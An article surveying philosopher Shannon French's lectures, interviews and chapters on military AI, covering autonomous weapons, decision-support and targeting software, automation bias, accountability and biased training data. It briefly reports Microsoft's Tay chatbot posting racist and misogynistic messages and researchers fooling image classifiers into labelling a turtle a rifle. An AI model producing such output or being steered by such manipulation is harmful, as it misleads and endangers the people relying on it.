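# Shannon E. French's public talks and media interviews on AI in warfare

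## Who Shannon French is and where she has spoken about military AI

Shannon E. French is an American philosopher who specialises in military ethics, which covers when a country may fight, how its forces must behave in war, and how fighting affects the people who do it. She is a professor of philosophy at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio, and has a second appointment in its law school. Since 2018 she has lectured and given interviews on artificial intelligence in war. She has spoken to US Marines, security researchers at Harvard and naval officers in Pakistan, and on a Mexican talk show.

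### Career

French received her doctorate from Brown University in 1997 and joined the US Naval Academy at Annapolis the same year, teaching there for eleven years. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists "Military Ethics - The Code of the Warrior" among her courses there. Her book *The Code of the Warrior* studies the values of warrior cultures past and present. French uses the term "warrior's code" to mean the moral rules by which fighting forces restrain themselves and define who they are. The book was published in 2003, with a second edition in 2017 and a third in 2025.

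She rose to associate chair of the Academy's division of leadership, ethics and law, then moved to Case Western Reserve in 2008. There she designed the first master's programme in military ethics in the United States, which opened in 2017 and which she still directs. For 17 years she was also Inamori Professor in Ethics and ran the university's Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence. She left that role at the end of 2025, according to her current faculty page, Case Western Reserve University's *Shannon French*. Older biographies, such as Simons Center's *Shannon French*, still list her as the centre's director. Sources also differ on when she held a visiting chair in ethics at the foundation of the Army's Command and General Staff College. Her faculty page gives 2010 to 2017, while her curriculum vitae gives 2017 onwards.

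French both lectures to the defence establishment and works with it. She advises the Institute for Defense Analyses and the RAND Corporation on ethical, legal and social issues, and she has been ethics lead or a primary researcher on projects funded by the Office of Naval Research and by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. This work gives her a close view of how militaries buy and test technology, but it also gives her some stake in the idea that proper review can make military AI acceptable. In one of her chapters, for example, she counts growing demands for ethical review from DARPA, which has funded her, among the hopeful signs.

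French was interested in military technology before she began giving talks on AI. She co-founded a research consortium on emerging military technologies that ran from 2009, spoke in Arizona in 2012 on the conflict between technology and the warrior's code, and co-wrote a conference paper on drone ethics in 2014. Her first talk with AI in the title was in May 2018.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

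Most public argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. French often calls them LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapons systems. She thinks this focus is too narrow. *War and Technology*, her 2022 book chapter, is mostly about decision-support systems, which give a human commander information, predictions or recommendations and leave the decision to the human. Her examples include programs that plan routes, help medics choose whom to treat, or estimate whether a stranger is hostile. AI-assisted targeting is the use of such systems to find, identify or rank targets.

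A story in the chapter helps to distinguish these. In Somalia in 1992, Colonel Michael Campbell, a US Marine commanding a tank unit, had orders to destroy three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor civilian community. As his unit came into range, the tanks' turrets turned towards it. His subordinates begged to fire first, and his superiors shouted over the radio for him to attack. Campbell refused, perhaps out of instinct or perhaps because something looked wrong in the way the turrets moved. Then the hatches opened, and Somali children climbed out and ran home. The crews had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing in them.

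Campbell had no AI. If a decision-support system had matched the shapes to known tanks, registered the moving turrets and put a recommendation to fire on his screen, the decision would still have been his. French worries that such a confident recommendation would have added to the pressure he was already under to shoot.

Suppose next that the software also aimed the gun but could not fire it until Campbell pressed a key. This puts a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out, so the children live if Campbell withholds approval.

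Someone launches an autonomous weapon, perhaps from many miles away, with instructions to destroy any tanks in the area. The software finds three and attacks them. A person chose to launch the weapon, but nobody on the spot has the chance to hesitate before it attacks.

The case also shows why it is hard to follow the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and aim only at combatants. The three objects in Somalia really were tanks, and a program that identified tanks perfectly would have been right about all of them. The harder and more important question was who was inside. French quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who argues more generally that the laws of war define a civilian mostly as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no definite criteria to encode. He adds that a robot's sensors can establish that something is human but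 not much else.

This is only one anecdote, though, and the man who hesitated turned out to be right. If there had been soldiers in the tanks, Marines might have died because he hesitated. The story shows what kind of judgment an autonomous weapon removes, but not how often that judgment is correct.

Some real systems are hard to classify. In *Controlling Command*, Giordano and Annett (2026) describe a spectrum on which people may be in, on or out of the loop, and say it also matters which tasks they control and when they can intervene. A person "on" the loop watches a machine act by itself and can stop it. French draws the line at whether humans can override the machine's targeting decisions. That line is awkward to apply to a weapon that fires by itself while a supervisor holds a veto, because the weapon meets the usual definition of autonomous even though a human can override it.

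The veto may not be much of a safeguard, either. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, recall that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft that the system had misidentified as Iraqi rockets. The soldiers could have stopped it but did not. By French and Lindsay's account, the radar system of the warship USS Vincennes classed an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet in July 1988, and none of the eighteen people in the command crew disagreed, although the aircraft was broadcasting civilian signals. The crew authorised the shot, and all 290 people on board the airliner died. French and Lindsay attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over human judgment. They propose that AI give commanders options to consider and leave the decision to them.

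French also wants to distinguish decision-support systems that describe people from those that label them hostile. She discusses an imagined example from the writers Daniel Eichler and Ronald Thompson, in which an application warns a soldier that three men are a kilometre away and closing, and gives them a 59 percent chance of being hostile. It then offers the options of investigating further, handing the men over to a drone, or arranging a strike. Eichler and Thompson would address the danger of overreaction by teaching soldiers more about statistics. French thinks this misses the point, because the label "hostile", even with a percentage, does part of the judging. If the software reported only where the men are, what they are doing and how they look, the soldier would be left to judge whether they are hostile. That seems right, but I suspect the distinction would be hard to maintain in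 practice, since picking out these three men and not three others already involves a judgment.

Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drones flew entirely outside their operators' control, using algorithms trained to seek out fuel canisters. One made a navigation error and exploded near three civilians who were running for shelter, killing all of them. Moffett calls it the first reported use of such weapons against civilians. Moffett also argues that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime, which would mean the attack had failed to distinguish military from civilian targets even before the drone went off course.

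### Appearances since 2018

The fullest record of French's appearances is a list on Case Western Reserve University's *Military Ethics* page. The latest talk it lists is from December 2022, and the latest broadcast or other media appearance is from November 2023. Her curriculum vitae lists the talks up to late 2020 in much the same words. Below, "title only" means that these two records give only a title, date and place, and "media item" means that the university lists the appearance among her media items.

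| Date | Title | Venue and audience | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2018 | "Code of the Robot: Military Virtues and Artificial Intelligence" | European conference of the International Society for Military Ethics (Euro-ISME), Toledo, Spain | Title only |
| 15 October 2018 | "Artificial Ethics? The Use of A.I. and Autonomous Weapons by the Military" | Anniversary lecture of an ethics institute, Mercyhurst University, Pennsylvania | Media item |
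| 28 March 2019 | "The Future of Military Values", with Lt. General Chris Miller | McCain Conference | Media item |
| 29 March 2019 | "From Targeting to Bioenhancement: High-Tech Issues in Military Ethics" | Plenary session, McCain Conference, US Naval Academy | Title only |
| 26 May 2019 | "iSoldier: Ethical Challenges for High-Tech Troops" | Euro-ISME conference, Vienna | Title only |
| 6 June 2019 | "Ethical Issues of Integrating A.I. in Military Decision-Making" | Security and Human Behavior, a research workshop, Harvard | Title only |
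| 26 June 2019 | "Ethics and Emerging Technology – Promises and Perils for the U.S. Army" | Named lecture on ethical leadership, Army War College, Pennsylvania | Title only |
| 12 December 2019 | "Maintaining a Warrior Ethos … Reconciling a Code of the Warrior with Automated Systems and Artificial Intelligence" | Marine officers, non-commissioned officers and officer candidates, Quantico, Virginia | Title only |
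| 10 or 11 March 2021 | "The Human Choices of Artificial Intelligence at War" | Podcast of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) | Recording |
| 28 June 2021 | "Biased Data, Killer Robots, and Other Issues in Artificial Intelligence (AI)" | Outlet not listed | Media item |
| 9 September 2021 | "Ethics and the Compound Security Environment: Robots, AI, and Emerging Tech" | Forum of the Joint Special Operations University, online | Title only |
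| 12 October 2021 | "Military Ethics and Codes of Honor in the High-Tech Era" | Philosophy and religion forum, University of Southern Mississippi, online | Title only |
| 31 May 2022 | "Ethics and Military AI" | Security and Human Behavior, Cambridge, online | Two related chapters on a Cambridge University website |
| October 2022 | Not listed | DARPA Forward, an event of the Pentagon's research agency | Absent from the university's list |
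| 5 December 2022 | "Emerging Ethical Issues in Military Tech" | Technology ethics workshop, Cleveland State University | Title only |
| 17 January 2023 | "What ISIS can teach us about drone warfare in Ukraine" | *On Shifting Ground*, Ray Suarez's programme on NPR | Short summary |
| Undated, probably 2025 | "AI in Military Decision-Making and the Warrior Code" | Podcast of the group AI and Faith, episode 42 | Episode and description |
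| Undated | Interview on AI, war and religion | *¡Qué Tal Fernanda!*, Mexican talk show | Short summary |
| Undated | "Ethical decision making: Codes and accountability in the AI era" | Pakistan Navy War College, Lahore | Short summary |

French was busiest in 2019. Besides addressing military and research audiences that year, she spoke on AI twice at her own university in October, at an event on the future of work and to a visiting committee. She may well have raised AI on other occasions whose titles do not mention it: the British government's event for the seventieth anniversary of the Geneva Conventions in October 2019, a talk to another of the university's visiting committees that November on ethics and the "human-tech interface", a keynote on the ethics of wargaming in June 2021, an interview about *The Code of the Warrior* that August, or a radio conversation about Ukraine in August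 2022. The titles are not enough to establish whether she did, or what she argued in Toledo under the title "Code of the Robot". The 2022 chapters are a better guide to her views, though they are not transcripts of her talks or interviews.

The March 2021 interview is episode 30 of Peace in a Pod, the podcast of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). PRIO's *The Human Choices of Artificial Intelligence at War* (2021) dates it 11 March, a day later than the university does. French appeared with Gregory Reichberg, who led PRIO's "Warring with Machines" project, of which she was a member. The project aimed to produce moral guidelines for using AI in physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning.

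The later dates are less certain. AI and Faith's *AI in Military Decision-Making and the Warrior Code* gives no date for its podcast episode. The group, which counts French among its advisers, includes the episode in *Artificial Intelligence and Warfare Resources*, a collection for its July and August 2025 theme, so mid-2025 is a reasonable guess. The collection also includes the Mexican broadcast interview, which host Fernanda Familiar conducted with Pablo Ruz Salmones, who also hosts the podcast. AI and Faith's *Exploring AI, Faith, and War* gives no date for that interview either.

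There is even less evidence for dating the Lahore lecture. Case Western Reserve University's notice of it, *CWRU’s Shannon French speaks to Pakistan Navy War College*, is undated. It calls French a professor of philosophy and law but leaves out the Inamori title, which the university was still using in its notice of the NPR interview, *Philosophy’s Shannon French outlines accountability in age of remote warfare*. The omission would fit a date after 2025, but it is weak evidence. French took questions by video from naval officers of Pakistan and 15 other predominantly Muslim countries, who asked about accusations of war crimes, autonomous weapons and accountability during and after conflicts. Another short biography, Case Western Reserve University's *Shannon E. French, PhD*, mentions a debate at the Oxford Union but doesn't give its date or motion, so it is unclear whether the debate concerned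 AI.

French seems to have stayed out of the public argument over the Pentagon's contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which escalated in February 2026. News and web searches found no comment from her. Five academics responded to the dispute in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Elke Schwarz, is a political theorist whom French quotes in both 2022 chapters.

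## The 2022 Cambridge talk on AI in command decisions

French gave "Ethics and Military AI" online on 31 May 2022 to the Workshop on Security and Human Behaviour at the University of Cambridge, a small, invitation-only annual meeting for people who study the human side of security. Its co-organiser Schneier (2022) writes in *Security and Human Behavior (SHB) 2022* that speakers get six to eight minutes each and discussion fills the rest of the time. French can't have covered much in that time. The participants' page, University of Cambridge's *Workshop on Security and Human Behaviour (SHB 2022)* (2022), links under her name to the two book chapters, "War and Technology" and the one she wrote with Lisa Lindsay.

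Ross Anderson, another of the organisers, announced running notes on the sessions in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Security and Human Behaviour 2022* (2022), which links to videos of all eight sessions. The arguments described below come from the chapters and from Anderson's notes on a talk French gave to the same workshop at Harvard in June 2019, not from the 2022 talk.

French's 2019 Harvard talk, "Ethical Issues of Integrating A.I. in Military Decision-Making", was the forerunner of the Cambridge talk. She had already spoken at the same workshop in 2013, 2014 and 2016, according to her curriculum vitae, but the titles of those talks were about the warrior's code and the duties of officers. Anderson followed the 2019 meeting remotely and summarised it in Light Blue Touchpaper's *SHB 2019* (2019). By his account, French warned against an AI arms race, asked what dissent would look like in an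 automated military, and argued that people would not treat a machine's recommendations as mere recommendations. She also asked whether such a system would offer "one option or several", a question that became central to her chapter with Lindsay.

### Software that fires nothing

French thinks the debate focuses too narrowly on autonomous weapons, partly because scholars have already given them so much attention. Other software can also have life-or-death consequences. In 2019, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, she said that people do not consider a system that distinguishes combatants from civilians lethal in itself, so it is not held to the ethical limits on lethal systems.

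She also thinks people misunderstand what this software does. A child who has seen cartoon turtles can recognise a real one in a zoo, French writes, but a program that has learned patterns from data cannot. She describes an experiment in which three computer scientists deliberately trained a bad program to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training pictures stood in snow, and none of the huskies did. Given 60 new pictures, the program labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Graduate students who had taken a machine learning course judged the program, and French thinks far too many of them trusted it until the experimenters explained the trick.

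"War and Technology" then examines three military uses, one of which is moving troops and equipment. Software could predict which unit will run out of which part, or guide a commander through unfamiliar terrain using more data than any scout could remember. But someone can hack the software or feed it stale information, and people tend to accept the route it gives them. French cites research by M. L. Cummings on automated planning. In one study Cummings describes, 40 percent of pilots who received a computer-generated flight plan reasoned less, or not at all, when the situation was uncertain. They deferred to wrong recommendations even though they had tools to check them.

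French accepts that some of these problems are practical rather than ethical, but says they become ethical when a military relies on the software without a backup or an override. Her example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose pilots could not take back control from the automated system before their aircraft crashed.

In medical triage, an algorithm could help a medic decide quickly whom to treat first. It might also spare the medic some moral injury, the damage people suffer when they lose confidence that they or others will act rightly. French doubts this second benefit. She draws on a term paper by Sara Gaines, a master's student at her university, to argue that a medic who follows the algorithm may still wonder whether they should have overridden it. Survivors often feel guilt even when they had no other choice.

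A lower error rate would not be enough for French either, because she also cares who bears the errors. She would not deploy a triage program that made fewer mistakes than medics but consistently underestimated the chances of patients of one race or gender. She also describes software that her child's summer camp offered for finding photographs of each camper. Of the six pictures it flagged as showing her daughter, four did, one showed another child, and one had no children in it. French emphasises that no reasonable person would have made those two mistakes. I find it more telling that the software missed 57 of the 61 photographs of her daughter that French found herself.

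The last use is identifying threats. French would welcome a system that helped troops avoid killing civilians or their own side, and she wants it to lean towards assuming that a stranger is a noncombatant. But it is hard to specify what the program should look for. Improvised bombs have no standard shape, and hostile intent is even harder to define because behaviour varies between cultures and under stress. She recalls a psychologist's testimony to Congress that the "science" behind detecting hostility from tiny facial expressions was "snake oil". Enemies will also learn to fool any system after meeting it once or twice, and troops who still trust it by then may be worse off than if they had never had it.

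### Why a human should decide

In their chapter, French and Lindsay argue that "human decision-making should not be ceded to machines". They start with automation bias, which can override a human decision without anyone intending it. Their main evidence is a 1990s flight-simulator experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which some participants flew with a computer aid and some without. The experimenters told those with the aid that it was fallible and that the other instruments were completely accurate. Participants with the aid noticed problems it did not announce 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it.

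Missing a problem because the machine gave no alert is an error of omission. People also make errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. In a small NASA simulator study from 1992, an automated checklist suggested shutting down one engine when the instruments indicated that the other was more badly damaged. Three quarters of the crews using it shut down the engine it named, compared with a quarter of the crews using a paper checklist. In recordings, the automated crews also discussed less information before acting.

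At Harvard, someone asked whether soldiers are especially gullible about algorithms. The answer, which Light Blue Touchpaper reports without naming the speaker, was that military culture teaches deference to authority, so automation bias may be a general weakness of hierarchies.

French and Lindsay then turn to deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. They follow Aristotle in treating virtue as a habit, and infer that officers who stop making hard decisions will get worse at them, and so be less able to notice when the software goes wrong. They compare this skill to celestial navigation, which the Naval Academy dropped from its requirements and later restored because sailors needed it both as a backup and to spot faulty GPS. The analogy is plausible, but it is not evidence that moral judgment decays in the same way as navigation.

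French and Lindsay also deny that handing decisions to AI would win wars. The popular claim that the faster side wins comes from a model of air-to-air combat, and they cite critics who doubt that the model applies to fighting in cities, where many levels of command make decisions at once. Programmed systems are also predictable and can be hacked, while human soldiers are hard to reprogram.

The final issue is responsibility. If troops attack the only target a system offers them and innocent people die, investigators could blame the manufacturer, the programmers or the technician on the ground, and perhaps nobody would answer for the deaths. French and Lindsay argue that if the machine has no power to decide, the humans in charge remain culpable and have a reason to check its work.

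In the simulator studies, as on the USS Vincennes, humans already had the authority to decide. The evidence for automation bias therefore counts against letting a machine decide, but it counts equally against assuming that giving humans that authority solves the problem. Much of the solution has to lie in how the machine presents its advice.

### How the option generator works

Under the option-generator model, the software takes in data about the surroundings, the relevant law and rules of engagement, and the military's objectives, from the immediate fight to the wider strategy. It gives the commander neutral observations, reminders of the rules and several courses of action. If there is time, it adds the advantages and disadvantages of each. French and Lindsay insist that it never offer only one course, because a single option becomes "the voice of authority". The commander interprets the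 law, makes the decision, and may reject a legal option that seems wrong.

The model is meant to counter the effects of stress on judgment. People under fire can suffer tunnel vision, be overwhelmed by information, or believe they have only two choices when they have more. French and Lindsay use the example of the killings at Haditha, Iraq, in November 2005, when US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians after a bomb killed one of their own. According to an analysis they cite, the Marines failed to notice that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. An AI system might have reported that the car appeared to be civilian and was not carrying a heavy load, and might have reminded the Marines that they could not fire unless fired upon.

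To see how this might work for a commander, take an invented case. An outpost has wounded soldiers and enough blood for six hours. The battalion commander assumes she must either send a convoy through a crowded market or leave the wounded to wait. The software combines maps, drone images, reports of mines and her orders, and puts three options on her screen:

- The market road takes 40 minutes, but an attack on the convoy there would probably hit civilians.
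- The ridge road takes two hours with engineers clearing the way. There are two reports of mines, one of them four days old.
- A helicopter takes 15 minutes, but the enemy fired missiles from that valley last week.

The software does not rank the options. The commander sees that the wounded can wait long enough for the convoy to take the ridge road, and she would rather risk her own engineers than the people in the market, so she sends the convoy over the ridge. The list helps her avoid a false dilemma, but she still makes the decision and bears the blame for it.

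### What the list leaves out

Suppose the market closes in 90 minutes. The convoy could wait and then take the market road, arriving after 130 minutes with no crowd and no reported mines. This is probably the best plan, but the software never generated it because the programmers assumed that every convoy would leave immediately. Seeing three options may make the commander less likely to think of a fourth, because the list looks complete.

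A list of options helps prevent errors of commission because it gives the commander no single instruction to obey. It does much less to prevent errors of omission. Skitka's participants missed problems that the aid failed to announce, and for the same reason a commander could miss plans that the software doesn't propose. A designer could also satisfy French and Lindsay's rule by offering one sensible option and two absurd ones, which amounts to a single recommendation.

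A related tension in the chapter is that French and Lindsay want the software to produce "appropriate" options that balance legal, ethical and practical limits, but they also want humans to interpret the law. A program cannot leave out the inappropriate options without doing some of that interpretation itself. Their sample messages have the same problem. One begins "Likely civilians detected", which makes part of the judgement for the human, just as the label "hostile" does in the example French criticises in "War and Technology". French prefers to err towards noncombatant status, which gives her a reason to treat the two labels differently, because mistakenly labelling someone a civilian is less likely to get an innocent stranger killed. But the "civilian" label isn't neutral, and a mistake could still get a soldier killed.

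Some of these problems look fixable. The commander could write down her own plan before opening the list, or the software could show the options it discarded and the rule it used, though both take time. Neither chapter reports a test of the option-generator model, so it is an open question whether commanders choose better with several options than with one or none.

### When there is no time to deliberate

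French and Lindsay propose weighing pros and cons only "where time permits". When time is short, their model is limited to brief observations and reminders, which could still help. They cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a second voice asking whether the group should really be doing this was enough to break the hold of a corrupt authority. A well-timed reminder of the rules of engagement might work the same way on a frightened soldier.

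The model's value is less clear for a crew that believes a missile will hit in seconds. Reading several options takes longer than reading one, and doing nothing also has consequences. French and Lindsay's reply that speed is overrated is convincing for planning and for much urban fighting. It is weaker for air defence, the setting of two of their own cautionary cases, the Vincennes and the Patriot missiles. They do not say what the system should do if the commander fails to choose.

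Time can also run short when there are too many decisions, even if none is urgent. In the 2026 Iran war, the US military reportedly used its Maven Smart System for large-scale AI-assisted targeting. In a hypothetical case where software proposes 300 targets and one officer reviews them all in a twelve-hour shift, each target gets 2 minutes and 24 seconds. With three options for each target, the officer would have 900 options to review in the same shift. The officer would still approve every strike, but would have little time for the checking that French and Lindsay want.

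### If the machine decides better

The strongest argument against the model starts from all the human weaknesses the chapters describe and reaches the opposite conclusion. French and Lindsay acknowledge that software can weigh more factors at once than most people can. If the software's preferred plan saved more lives over many trials than commanders' own choices, hiding that plan among alternatives would lead to more deaths. Leaving the final decision to a person would then look like a way to ensure there is someone to blame.

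The chapters allow several replies to a claim that the software is superior. An average can conceal errors that fall on one group, and software that did well in tests may do worse against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Officers who always defer to the software will also be poor at taking over when it fails. These are good reasons to distrust the claim, but most of them concern performance, so better testing could in principle answer them. The argument from responsibility would hold even if the machine were more accurate. French and Lindsay say that war has profound human costs and that humans should therefore bear its moral weight. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths will not find that sufficient.

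How much this matters depends on how capable the machines are, and "War and Technology" is dated on that point. French wrote that AI was "nowhere near" human-like general intelligence, and a shorter version published by AI and Faith repeats the remark. She also thought salespeople were promising abilities AI would not have for decades, if ever. The full chapter cites web pages she consulted on 28 August 2021, so she finished it then or later, and it was online by the Cambridge workshop in May 2022. Since then, general-purpose models have become able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

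That progress weakens the strategic argument most. French and Lindsay expected talented human strategists to prevail only until AI became as flexible as the human mind, so this part of their case was always temporary. Automation bias, however, may get worse as the software improves, because people will have more reason to trust it and less practice catching its remaining mistakes.

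## Public lectures and interviews on autonomous weapons, bias and accountability

French has also discussed military AI with general audiences in a public lecture, on a panel in Cleveland, on podcasts and on public radio. Only the March 2019 panel, which she moderated, has a full transcript.

### The Mercyhurst lecture and the Cleveland panel

According to her curriculum vitae, French gave a lecture titled "Artificial Ethics?" at Mercyhurst University in October 2018 to mark the tenth anniversary of its Evelyn Lincoln Institute for Ethics and Society. No recording or report of the lecture has been found, so her argument is unknown.

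Less than five months later she chaired a public panel with a similar title at her own university. It took place on 6 March 2019 at the Tinkham Veale University Center, according to *Are We Ready for Artificial Ethics?* (2019), a notice Case Western Reserve University posted that day. *Are We Ready for Artificial Ethics* (French, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is a transcript of the panel, including questions from the audience, although it looks like a co-written article. It appeared in the *International Journal of Ethical Leadership*, which French edited.

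The panellists were Kiju Lee, an engineer who builds robot swarms; Susannah Rose, a bioethicist at the Cleveland Clinic; and Margaret Kibben, a retired rear admiral and former chief of chaplains of the US Navy. French mostly asked them questions.

She pressed Lee on whether her robots could end up as weapons. Lee was about to start a DARPA-funded project on swarms that would help troops search damaged cities and spot hazards. Lee replied that such robots could do good or harm depending on who used them, and that she knew of no feature that would guarantee ethical use. She thought policymakers and society had to deal with that problem. French called this a fair answer and thought it showed why ethicists need to be involved.

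French then asked all three about automation bias, using her own GPS as an example. She obeys every turn in unfamiliar places but laughs at it where she knows the way. Kibben thought people defer to machines for the same reasons they defer to other people, from low self-esteem to laziness. Rose disagreed. She said clinicians in hospitals often follow the software's recommendations, especially when they are in a hurry, and attempts to change this have had limited success. But she said patients generally do better with these tools than without them.

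French asked whether it would help if the software always gave at least two choices, which is the idea behind her option-generator model. Rose thought it might, and that offering two options makes sense when the software gives one a 75 percent chance of success and the other 74 percent. But Rose objected that presenting them as equals when one is clearly better gives the user a false choice. French found this intriguing but did not answer it. The pros and cons in her model could partly address the objection when there is time to read them.

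French suggested that people should be able to ask a system why it recommends something, so that a driver whose GPS avoids a road, for example, could find out whether there is traffic. She also asked Kibben whether software could act as an automated conscience, or "robo chaplain", for people under stress. Kibben disliked the phrase and was wary of the idea. She was happy for AI to create realistic exercises in which troops could practise ethical decisions, but she thought an AI adviser working in real time would miss too much of what was happening around it.

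### The podcasts and the Suarez interviews

French's interview for the Practical Ethics podcast, "Biased Data, Killer Robots, and Other Issues in Artificial Intelligence (AI)", is from June 2021. The questions and her answers are unknown.

French's two radio interviews with Ray Suarez are probably a single interview that aired twice. The producer's page, World Affairs' *Podcasts*, dates the first appearance to 18 August 2022. The description in World Affairs' *“The Code of the Warrior” and Ethics on the Modern Battlefield* covers honour in war and the changing field of military ethics but does not mention AI. On 16 January 2023 the producer released a programme on drone warfare in Ukraine, and World Affairs (2023) describes French's part in it in almost the same words.

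The other half of the January programme, an interview with the journalist Azmat Khan, also looks reused. Its description closely matches World Affairs' (2022) description of an interview with her released on 15 August 2022. The producer seems to have combined two August interviews and added a new opening about Iranian drones. Only comparing the recordings could confirm this.

Accounts of the January programme also differ on who said what. Case Western Reserve University's notice credits French with outlining accountability in remote warfare and the importance of civilian oversight. But World Affairs attributes both topics to Khan, who won a Pulitzer Prize for uncovering the US military's systematic failure to investigate civilian casualties in the fight against ISIS. French joins afterwards to talk about military ethics. Maine Public's listing, *On Shifting Ground with Ray Suarez* (2023),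 mentions only Khan.

The producer is more likely than the university to know what its own programme covered, so the university probably attributed Khan's topics to French. French may well favour civilian oversight, but the programme is weak evidence of this, and she does not argue for it in "War and Technology" either.

Pablo Ruz Salmones, who runs an AI company in Mexico, interviewed French for episode 42 of the AI and Faith podcast. The podcast's description of the episode lists two questions: whether machines should make decisions in war, and whether Silicon Valley's motto "move fast and break things" can apply to the military. The description does not include French's answers, and no transcript was found.

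Her written work suggests she would reject the motto. In an essay for the same group, French calls the military's "arms race" attitude to technology reckless and warns against a "mad rush" to deploy AI first. "War and Technology" gives examples of harmful haste. The US military gave troops in Vietnam M-16 rifles that were prone to jamming, and sent personnel into irradiated areas before anyone understood the effects of nuclear weapons.

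French went further at the Cleveland panel, saying that the United States should let Russia and China deploy military AI first. She was replying to Andy Podgurski, a computer scientist in the audience, who had said that AI was better understood as statistical pattern recognition than as something like a human mind. If the Russian and Chinese systems couldn't do what the sellers had promised, she argued, that would be a weakness to exploit. She said she was "dead serious." In "War and Technology" she makes the milder claim that the first side to deploy a technology does not always gain the advantage.

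The milder claim is easier to defend. Waiting helps if the rival's system fails, but if it works, the side that waited is at a disadvantage until it catches up. That risk has grown since 2019 because AI has become far more capable. But a military can develop and test a system without rushing to use it, and most of what French writes about haste supports doing that.

### Would robots fight more lawfully than soldiers?

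The main ethical argument for autonomous weapons, as French describes it, is that machines lack the human weaknesses that lead to atrocities. She considers the roboticist Ronald Arkin one of its strongest proponents. Arkin cites surveys in which military personnel admitted to unethical views about obeying the laws of war. He argues that fear and rage can overwhelm even trained soldiers, and that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to follow those laws amid the horror of battle. He thinks robots could do better because they would feel neither emotion.

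Arkin also made this argument in a public lecture at Penn State on 15 March 2018, seven months before French spoke at Mercyhurst. According to the abstract, in the Rock Ethics Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant* (2018), the machines might significantly reduce civilian casualties, and the lecture would present ways to restrain them from illegal or immoral actions.

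French first replies that Arkin compares imperfect humans with theoretical future robots, which makes his claim hard to test or refute. The objection is fair, but it is equally hard to show that future robots would do worse.

She also denies that soldiers are doomed to commit crimes under stress. She says that violations are the exception in regular, well-disciplined units, and that research on dehumanisation and the causes of war crimes can improve training. That is a good reason not to give up on soldiers, but it does not refute Arkin. His argument depends on robots committing fewer violations than well-trained humans do, not on war crimes being common.

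A more promising reply starts from French's point elsewhere in the chapter that tragic mistakes are more common than deliberate crimes against civilians. Suppose soldiers make 1,000 decisions to fire and 20 are wrong, 5 because of rage or panic and 15 because someone mistook a civilian for a fighter. A robot without emotions would avoid the first 5, but if it misidentified people 30 times, it would still make more wrongful attacks than the soldiers. If it misidentified them only 10 times, Arkin would be right about the numbers. So the answer depends heavily on how well the robot can identify people, which a lack of emotion does not guarantee.

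The laws of war also require proportionality, meaning expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. French quotes Noel Sharkey's view that robots have no way to judge this and that no known metric objectively measures disproportionate suffering. On this view, a robot could identify every fighter correctly and still be unable to determine when an attack would kill too many bystanders.

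Emotions can also prevent killing. French notes that troops often show compassion and restraint, even at great risk to themselves. She does not use this point directly against Arkin, but it is relevant to his argument. A machine that cannot panic also cannot feel pity, so its designers would have to reproduce the effects of pity with rules.

French also draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who objects to what robotic warfare does to the side that uses it. Vallor argues that it lets a privileged minority detach itself further from the horrors of war, which she considers inconsistent with courage, justice and empathy. She also doubts that it would make civilians safer overall, since one-sided warfare may help groups such as ISIS recruit. The recruitment argument depends on evidence about why people join such groups. The argument from virtue would apply even if robots killed fewer civilians,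 but it also applies to remotely piloted drones and may not persuade someone who cares mostly about casualties.

The Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows the danger of weapons already in use but is a poor test of Arkin's proposal, which depends on effective legal and moral restraints.

### From biased data to a wrong target

At the Cleveland panel, French used a beauty contest to explain biased data. An online company called Beauty AI had set out to choose winners more objectively than human judges could. But the people training the system had shown it only faces they considered beautiful, so it picked similar faces. Rose added that it had rated some racial groups as more attractive than others. She also noted that facial recognition software tends to be less accurate for women and minorities, particularly women of colour.

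French gives other civilian examples in "War and Technology". Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter and soon began posting racist and misogynistic messages. Medical systems whose training data lack racial diversity can harm patients if doctors rely on them too much. She quotes the writer Cathy O'Neil, who calls the choice of which data to include or leave out "fundamentally moral".

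The same problem can affect targeting. Before a program can learn to recognise a threat, someone has to choose examples and decide which count as hostile. French cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin on how hard it is to interpret behaviour across cultures, races, genders and ages, especially under stress. If the people choosing the examples misunderstand what they see, the program will learn their mistake and may present it to a soldier as an objective finding.

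A program might be trained on video from a valley where farmers work by day and fighters move at night, then used by the military in a hotter valley where farmers water their fields after dark. If it wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 farmers as fighters in the first valley and 200 of 1,000 in the second, the average error rate is 11 percent, but farmers in the second valley face ten times the risk. French objects to similarly uneven error rates in medical triage software.

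More varied data would help with the farmers. Rose said at the panel that the models that worsen healthcare inequalities might also help reduce them. Deliberate deception is harder to fix. French describes how MIT researchers manipulated images and objects until Google's image software classified a cat as guacamole and a turtle as a rifle. An enemy could use similar tricks to hide a weapon or make a harmless object look dangerous.

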